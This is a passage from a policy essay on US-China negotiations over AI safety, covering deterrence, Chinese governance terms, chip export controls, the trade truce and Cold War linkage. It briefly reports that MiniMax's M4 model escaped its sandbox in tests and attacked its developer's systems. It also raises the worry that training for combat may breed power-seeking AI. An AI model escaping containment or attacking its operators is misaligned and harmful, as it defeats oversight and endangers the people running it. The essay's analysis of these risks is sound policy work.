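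Deterrence of this kind is hard to combine with the commanding lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want, because it depends on each country preventing its rival from gaining one. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI might help one country find the other's nuclear missiles and submarines. Even the suspicion that it could would push the weaker side to keep its weapons ready to fire at short notice, so American strength would make a Chinese attack more likely.

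### Where deterrence could fail

A country whose data centre is sabotaged loses machines but keeps its knowledge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips, and ways to spread training over many sites, will eventually let a country advance without relying on a few large, visible data centres. Threats of sabotage would then delay superintelligence without preventing it. Defenders of such threats can accept this because a delay would leave more time for alignment research and negotiation. It would also apply to both sides, unlike a delay that Washington imposed on itself.

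A more serious worry is that the milder forms of attack may stop working. Companies and governments will guard their most important projects better than ordinary networks, perhaps with AI that constantly finds and repairs flaws. If hackers and saboteurs can't get in, the only threat left is a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that cyberattacks had rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wartime. Models such as Mythos have since made cyberattacks easier, but they also help defenders, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

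A government could also bomb a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve such attacks for the last resort, but a government would reach that point sooner if earlier measures failed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an unrestrained race also raises the danger of nuclear war, and they do not claim to know which danger is greater.

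They also worry that the standoff would make each country want AI that is good at watching, outwitting and overpowering an enemy. Training for those skills might encourage the power-seeking that alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Governments would probably want loyal and combative systems even without the standoff, so it is uncertain how much danger it would add.

Finally, the threat restrains a government only if that government knows about it and believes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying from nuclear security, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Each side in the Cold War could recognise a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, so a government that wants to deter its rival would have to say in advance what level of capability it would not tolerate. The statements that Washington and Beijing published after their 2026 summits set no such limit.

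## The Chinese government's terms

The Chinese government wants AI to stay under human control and is willing to discuss with Washington how to keep it there. It also wants equal treatment from the United States, a central role for the United Nations in writing international rules, and an end to restrictions on technology. Officials present these as parts of one position, so an American negotiator who cares only about human control still has to decide how to respond to the rest.

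### What Xi has asked for

Xi set out China's position most fully on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the speech, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This was clearly aimed at the United States, which he didn't name but which justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

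Xi raised trade and AI together again at the White House on September 24. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of his remarks, he asks for fair treatment of Chinese companies just before calling for AI to be kept "always under human control". In the Chinese text, carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, he compared healthy competition to a race in which the runners chase each other, and contrasted it with a fight that one side has to lose. In the talks that followed, he told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

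Equal standing is part of what Beijing means by "strategic stability", the phrase both governments have used since May. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares their accounts of that month's summit. The White House used the phrase to introduce a list of deals. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, used it to mean that Washington should keep competition within "proper limits", accept China's path of development and respect its "core interests", above all on Taiwan. On that reading, a quarrel over Taiwan would be a reason to suspend talks on AI, even if those talks were going well.

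### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", in Xinhua's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On that view, a country that withholds chips or models deprives everyone else. In 2026 Xi asked for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. Such a process would give a say to many countries that want access to the technology but have no frontier developers, and they would have little reason to approve of American export controls.

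China has also built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), as well as Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on July 31 (Fudan University, 2026). The organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is independent of the UN. The ministry described the organization's aims as cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI, and did not mention any power to inspect laboratories or hold back a model.

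The partnerships that Xi announced the next day concern access to AI more than safety. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses, work with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The conference also produced separate action plans on development and ethics, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

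Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw poorer countries towards Chinese technology. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists published at Stanford, she adds that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been very successful, but that this offer is more attractive than most. In talks with Washington, the organisation's main value to Beijing is probably political, because it lets China claim to speak for other countries as well when it objects to rules written by Americans.

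### A safety agreement under chip controls

Some Chinese commentators argue that a safety agreement signed while American chip controls remain in place would keep China in second place. This could happen even if the rules were the same for both countries. Suppose they set a common ceiling on the compute for any one training run, and American companies have ten times as many chips. Both sides could train models of the same size, but the Americans could try ten designs for every Chinese one and run ten times as many copies of the best. If the two countries agreed to a pause instead, American companies would already have better models when it started, and they would still have more chips when it ended. Common safety tests could have a similar effect if the US government wrote them and used the results to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets.

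Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong province, told readers to expect no American compromise on export controls and accused Washington of using the talks to push through global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Scholars at Fudan University are more measured, calling chips the most practical and most easily checked test of both sides' sincerity about AI talks. They also think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. American rules from January 2026 require sellers to pay Washington a share of the revenue and to route the chips through the United States for testing, which has made Chinese buyers worry about tampering and backdoors.

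The government itself has so far attacked the controls more than safety agreements. According to a Wallstreetcn headline, its Commerce Ministry in September described American complaints about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as technological hegemony and an attempt to monopolise computing power. In his speeches, Xi presents the controls as illegitimate. From this, writers such as Chen Xia conclude that American safety proposals serve the same purpose as the controls.

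American officials have made that conclusion easier to draw. The Fudan scholars quote Bessent as saying that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American values into best practices and then "roll those out to the world". In his September plan, Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

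The argument is strong against a high ceiling on compute or a short pause, but very weak against an incident channel or human control of weapons, since neither depends on who has more chips. A ceiling as low as MIRI's would even restrict training more in the United States than in China, because American companies would have to leave most of their chip advantage unused, although they could still run more copies of existing models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, which also makes its complaint about restrictions harder to make.

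### How seriously official policy takes loss of control

The best guide to official thinking is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The first version appeared in 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" and wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect even humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment judged that version 2.0 covered a significantly wider range of risks than the first, including effects on the labour market, while keeping the Communist Party's usual focus on content.

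TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it that September and goes further. Its preface warns that models have begun to improve themselves recursively, and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of what follows. Amodei gave much the same reason for slowing down that month, but the committee proposes to manage the danger while development continues. The opening of its chapter on principles still makes innovation the top priority. A new appendix covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

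Outside specialists disagree about how much the leadership has absorbed concerns about AI alignment. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says in the DigiChina collection that the July speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she is not sure he means what alignment researchers mean. "Controllable" AI can also mean AI that obeys the party or doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech seemed to be about preserving human judgement and power in general. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the same speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xi's sentence can be read that way, but it doesn't show that he would accept a halt.

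Most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that ranking before version 3.0 came out, so official concern may have grown since.

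### What regulators require of developers

The framework is guidance. China regulates AI through many narrow rules instead of one general law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) lists rules introduced or implemented that year on agents, companion chatbots, synthetic media and labelling AI-generated content. It also finds that the authorities have shifted from writing rules to enforcing them.

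The older rules on generative AI probably matter most to the developer of a large model. They have concentrated on filing models with the regulator, moderating content and handling data properly, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The filing requirement gives officials a point at which they can stop a product. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China therefore has a release gate in place before any Chinese company builds a model like Anthropic's Mythos. But a process designed to catch forbidden content won't necessarily catch a model that can hack into a bank. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the DigiChina collection that China still regulates applications closely but places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

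Version 3.0 sketches a stricter system, in which companies assess their own models, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, admitted to CCTV News that much of the testing does not yet exist. He said China urgently needed routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. A state-led benchmark announced in July, which Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, deals with data leaks and false answers, which are worth measuring but are separate problems from loss of control.

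The courts also put some pressure on AI developers. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion, a person harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, according to the official commentary, developers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. Broader safety standards covering development through deployment are on the way, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no date for them in the November reports.

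### Where Chinese experts disagree

Chinese scholars have argued for cooperation in more detail than their government has. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the May summit and noted that none were official policy. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the two governments to resume official talks. The collection's nearest thing to an official statement came from Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, who wanted both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

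Two Tsinghua University scholars differ over how much the countries should attempt. Xiao Qian calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as exercises in which both sides practice responding to an AI accident. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and by agreeing on red lines and detailed ways to assess risk. He doesn't think anyone will ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether.

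Chinese experts disagree more sharply over which countries should negotiate the rules. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argues that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. It also warns that loss of control could spread into nuclear, biological and financial crises, which is hard to reconcile with the other state-affiliated institute's medium-to-low ranking. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Her view fits Xi's speeches better, but a rule on frontier models that had to satisfy dozens of governments would take much longer to write.

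Cai also sets conditions for accepting American safety proposals. She would exchange incident reports and methods for testing models if both sides did so. She thinks China would refuse to be "folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone had defined, and she warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Careful drafting could address these concerns, but not Chen Xia's. He thinks the talks themselves were a manoeuvre before November's congressional elections, after which Washington would go back to containing China.

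He was partly right. He predicted "toothless" clauses, and the September agreement set no limits on any model. Washington tightened its chip controls about two weeks after the elections, but it had been tightening them for years, before and after elections, so the timing is weak evidence of why Trump agreed to talk.

### Doubts on both sides

American sceptics suspect that China wants talks to buy time. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes this view to analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations. It also reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, believes earlier technology dialogues with China had plenty of process but little substance.

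The party's power over companies adds to the suspicion. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so an American developer that shares a testing method with a Chinese company has to assume that the state can obtain it too. The same power could make an agreement easier to carry out, because a Chinese company would be far less able than an American one to resist a government order to stop a training run. But outsiders would have no independent Chinese court or press to tell them whether the run had stopped.

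Americans also remember a 2015 pledge that they believe China broke. In September of that year, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a hacking campaign it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had violated the pledge. China denied the accusation. Like the current AI statements, the pledge gave neither side any right to inspect.

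There is also a gap between policy and what laboratories do. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested Chinese coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Practice may now be changing. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported in early December that DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. It also reported that MiniMax had withheld some abilities from the public version of its new model, M4. In tests, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weakness, and had escaped its sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own systems. Only a few approved research institutions in China will get the full abilities, much as Anthropic gave Mythos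 to selected organisations outside China. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have a track record, and both companies' accounts are self-reported.

Beijing answers such doubts by saying, as Xi did in Shanghai, that China was "continuously improving laws, regulations, policies". It can also fairly point out that Chinese developers must file their models with a regulator, while Bessent said in May that everything American developers had done with their government on safety was voluntary.

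Chinese scholars have their own reasons to doubt American promises. Scholars at Fudan University expect American political divisions, both parties' hard line on China and disagreements between agencies to limit what any dialogue can achieve. They point out that the second round of the Geneva talks never took place after Trump returned to office. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the leaders had discussed chips at the May summit. Trump said the subject "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up", and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy. Any safety commitment that Trump makes without Congress will also depend on his successor, who takes office in January 2029.

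## Whether the trade war rules out a safety agreement

The AI agreements of 2026 came out of the same meetings as the tariff truce, so a trade dispute doesn't rule out every safety agreement, though it could still rule out the ambitious ones. Tariffs are probably a smaller obstacle than the controls each government places on technology the other needs, because any limit on AI development would have to cover the chips the two countries are already fighting over.

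### From tariffs to a two-month truce

In April 2025 Trump raised American tariffs on Chinese goods in several steps, bringing the total added that year to 145 percent. China raised its additional tariffs on American goods to 125 percent and began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors, missiles and disk drives. In May, trade officials meeting in Geneva cut both countries' additional tariffs by 115 percentage points, leaving the American ones at 30 percent and the Chinese ones at 10 percent. Of the 115 points China removed, it cancelled 91 and suspended 24, and it has renewed that suspension ever since.

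The dispute then moved to technology. On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths and said foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. China could demand licences because it refined 91 percent of the world's rare earths in 2024, according to S&P Global figures cited in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

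Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan on October 30. Each side suspended its newest controls for a year, and Trump halved a 20 percent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl. China soon suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It kept the export licence requirement it had imposed on seven rare earths in April, and it still forbids sales of dual-use goods to the American military.

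At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two leaders created a Board of Trade to manage trade in what the White House called "non-sensitive goods". The board is working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of imports on each side, mostly farm products and items such as holiday decorations, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It leaves out chips, so it can make progress while the technology dispute continues. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group argued that starting with easy subjects could build trust, as quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). There is little sign of that yet, since Washington tightened its chip controls three days after the board first met, by video, on November 13.

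The truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026. In September, Bessent announced an extension to January 10, 2027. He had wanted to see if the two sides could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said China had kept its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained about rare-earth deliveries, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

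### One set of negotiators

On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. There, Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, both governments' summit statements included a channel for these warnings, while a separate team of diplomats might have taken that long to arrange a first meeting.

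The drawback of this arrangement became clear in November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes American export rules. But when it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips on November 16, it stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had described the AI dialogue in New York six days earlier. His department was therefore offering China cooperation on AI safety while drafting a rule to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. Officials in Beijing could reasonably treat the two as parts of one policy.

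The desire to protect trade relations can also hinder security measures. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump was only guessing at Lutnick's motives, but if he is right, a government that delays a chip control to protect trade might also keep quiet about a broken safety promise.

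### Chips for minerals

The US government has used chip export controls to bargain with China since 2025. In April of that year it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal for rare-earth magnets.

The truce rests on a similar exchange. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology controls and China keeps critical minerals flowing. The technology analyst Paul Triolo thought the May summit was mainly meant to reaffirm a pledge made in Busan that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation. He wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this did not appear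 to happen.

Because the two sides never wrote their bargain down, neither can easily prove that the other has broken it. American officials say that magnets are arriving too slowly. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the November rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Both complaints may be sincere. In the first example of the assurance game, a government holds back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too, and quarrels like this one lower its confidence. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after Shenzhen has no published text either.

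The truce is also too short for much planning. The first one lasted a year, but the extension lasts 61 days. That is long enough to choose contacts for an incident channel, but under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would have 120 days just to find and move their large clusters of chips. An agency has little reason to spend years developing inspection equipment when its inspectors' access depends on a relationship that comes up for renewal every two months. Frequent deadlines bring senior officials together, but they then spend much of their time on the deadline.

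### Technology controls during the talks

The first important change after Busan came in December 2025, when Trump loosened a control by saying that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department set the conditions in January, but by May Beijing was holding up the purchases. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina that Chinese AI companies wanted the chips, while security officials feared dependence on American technology. The offer therefore earned Washington less goodwill than it might have expected.

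Washington tightened other rules in the following months. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported on June 4 that China's Commerce Ministry had urged the US Commerce Department to "correct its erroneous practices" after the department moved to close "loopholes" in its chip controls. The two governments had announced their AI dialogue two weeks earlier. The next known official exchange on AI was in September, but neither government blamed the gap on the chip rules.

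In October both governments acted against each other's AI. On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

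These controls could complicate safety work. A Chinese laboratory might need a licence to let American specialists test an unreleased model on their own machines, although testing it through an interface would probably be allowed. The Commerce Ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, an aim American officials share.

A few days after China's proposal, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Neither government cancelled the AI dialogue, and Bessent still described its agenda in his November speech.

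### The remote-access rule

The November rule closes a gap in the American controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. Stan cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals would supply almost a third of China's most advanced computing power.

Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That many chips running at full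 speed could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft in about two weeks. The rule still permits fairly large training runs, though a frontier model needs far more compute.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Chinese companies can still rent chips for recommendation systems, and can rent capacity inside the United States.

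China called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures should Washington "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The suspension of China's export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to expire, so the ministry could easily have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, on November 24, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

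Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry's own institute, described the extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the previous suspension lasted a year, and this one lasts two months. Beijing avoided a dispute in November but will soon be able to threaten one again.

The rule doesn't seem to have disrupted the AI talks much. The day after it came out, EconoTimes still reported that the talks were due that month, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. China could have quietly called off a separate session of specialists, but that would have been an odd protest, because a cancellation nobody hears about puts little pressure on Washington.

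Earlier talks also survived trade disputes. The Biden administration tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and four weeks later Xi agreed to hold the first AI talks. Those talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, the same day Biden announced that he was raising tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. Disputes over Taiwan have disrupted talks more than trade disputes have. China suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Judging by this record, an arms sale to Taiwan is more likely than a chip rule to stop the AI dialogue.

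### Linkage in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to decide whether to tie security agreements to economic ones. Diplomats call it linkage when progress on one issue depends on concessions on another.

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement under which Washington would charge its normal tariffs on Soviet goods. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then added a condition to the trade bill that Congress had to pass: communist countries would get normal tariffs only if they let their citizens emigrate freely. The two men were thinking mainly of Soviet Jews. Gerald Ford signed the law in January 1975, and within days Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

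The Jackson–Vanik amendment failed in the short run to get what its sponsors wanted, and the United States and the Soviet Union lost a trade agreement because of it. Arms control continued. The two governments kept to the missile limits they had agreed in 1972, and in 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty, although the United States still did not apply normal tariffs to Soviet goods.

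The amendment also shows how Congress could obstruct a president who wants to trade chips for safety promises. Congress imposed the condition against the wishes of the Nixon and Ford administrations, which had negotiated with Moscow. One of the bills now before the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, which makes it harder for Trump to promise what Congress will do, so Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask to receive the chips first.

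The grain embargo of 1980 doesn't seem to have affected arms control much. Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by cancelling sales of 17 million tons of grain and asking the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II. The Senate never approved the treaty, but it was already short of support before the invasion. The two countries still largely observed its limits until 1986, and they opened talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981.

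The grain embargo did little to the Soviet army either. Moscow bought grain from Argentina and other sellers, and American farmers complained. Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan. Trade restrictions work badly when the target can buy the goods elsewhere. Chips are harder to replace than grain, so American controls should hurt China more than the embargo hurt the Soviet Union, but they also encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips.

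In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their medium-range missiles, while the United States and its allies were still restricting technology sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. They signed it even though a breach of those controls had caused public anger that year. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and members of Congress responded by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

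Gorbachev did have to stop linking a missile treaty to limits on missile defence. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he refused any deal on missiles unless Reagan confined research on his missile defence programme to the laboratory, and the talks failed. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to treat medium-range missiles separately, and the treaty was ready before the end of the year.

These cases are good evidence that rivals can make security agreements during an economic conflict, but weaker evidence that chip controls can stay out of an agreement on AI. CoCom restricted machine tools and computers, while the 1987 treaty dealt with missiles that the Soviet Union could build itself. A limit on compute would deal with chips, which are what Washington restricts. If Soviet missiles had depended on American engines, Gorbachev would surely have wanted to negotiate over engines too. The American and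 Soviet economies were also barely connected, so neither country could harm the other the way China can by withholding rare earths.

### Whether chips should be on the table

Greer said that September's talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Whether to keep excluding them depends on what kind of safety agreement the two governments want.

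The best argument for including chips is that Washington has little else to offer in return for a difficult concession. Suppose China would lose slightly by accepting inspections of its data centres and the United States would gain a good deal, while easing the chip controls would hurt the United States slightly and help China a good deal. Both countries would then be better off if they agreed to the two measures together.

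| Change | Value to the United States | Value to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China accepts inspections | 3 | −1 |
| Washington eases chip controls | −2 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

Both governments would be better off if the two changes were made together, but neither change would happen by itself because one government would lose by it. Negotiators who refuse to discuss chips would miss this agreement. Chips would also come up in any talks about limiting compute, since such a limit sets how many chips each country may use and for what.

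The strongest reply is that a safety promise is much easier to take back than a chip. If China stopped the inspections after two years, it would still have the chips. Let *r* be the probability that China keeps its promise. The United States then gets 1 with probability *r* and −2 otherwise, for an expected value of *r* − 2(1 − *r*), or 3*r* − 2. It should accept only if *r* is above two thirds. A government that thinks chips decide who wins the AI race would put the loss from selling them well above 2. If the loss were 4, the package would be worth −1 even if China kept every promise.

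John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, takes roughly that view. He welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

The United States might also trade access to chips for something China would have done anyway. If Beijing learned that it could get chips by agreeing to test its models for dangerous abilities, it would have a reason to stop testing until it got them. Singer and the Brookings authors want to keep chips out of the safety talks partly because they think each country has its own reasons to reduce the dangers. Beijing also held back from buying the H200 chips that Washington offered, so it might ask instead for the equipment to make its own, which Washington would find even harder to take back.

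Renting would remove part of the objection, because if Chinese companies used chips in American data centres, Washington could cut them off as soon as China broke the agreement. Suppose the United States would then lose 0.5 instead of 2 from a broken promise. The expected value would become *r* − 0.5(1 − *r*), or 1.5*r* − 0.5, and the United States could accept if *r* were above one third. The November rule allows Chinese companies to rent capacity inside the United States.

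China would like renting the chips less than owning them, because its developers would be training models on machines that a rival government could switch off and perhaps monitor. The security officials who resisted the H200 would probably resist renting too. But in the example, China would still gain if it valued renting at more than the 1 it gave up by accepting inspections.

Washington can continue to keep chips out of talks on modest agreements. China agreed to the incident channel on those terms in September, and the channel doesn't depend on who has more computing power. But a binding limit on development would involve inspectors counting China's chips, and it is hard to imagine Beijing allowing that while Washington refused to discuss how many it could buy.

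The subjects may come together in any case because their deadlines are close. The truce expires on January 10 and the suspension of the minerals ban on January 27. The November rule gives overseas data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence, until about the middle of February. Officials negotiating the next extension will therefore be dealing with tariffs, minerals and computing power at the same time, and the US Treasury will be involved in all three.

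## Whether knowing more about a rival slows a race or speeds it up

Whatever the United States and China decide about chips, they will also have to decide how much to tell each other about the AI they are building. In mathematical models of technology races by economists and political scientists, knowing more about a rival can speed up a race or slow it down, though advocates of talks often assume it will make rivals less afraid and so less hasty. In some models, a team that learns its rival is close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. In others, a team slows down only because it can see that its rival has slowed down too.

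### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses three quantities:

- *Capability* is how good a team is at building AI before it makes any effort at safety.
- *Safety level*, or *s*, is how much caution the team keeps, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without disaster if the team wins.
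- *Enmity*, or *e*, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

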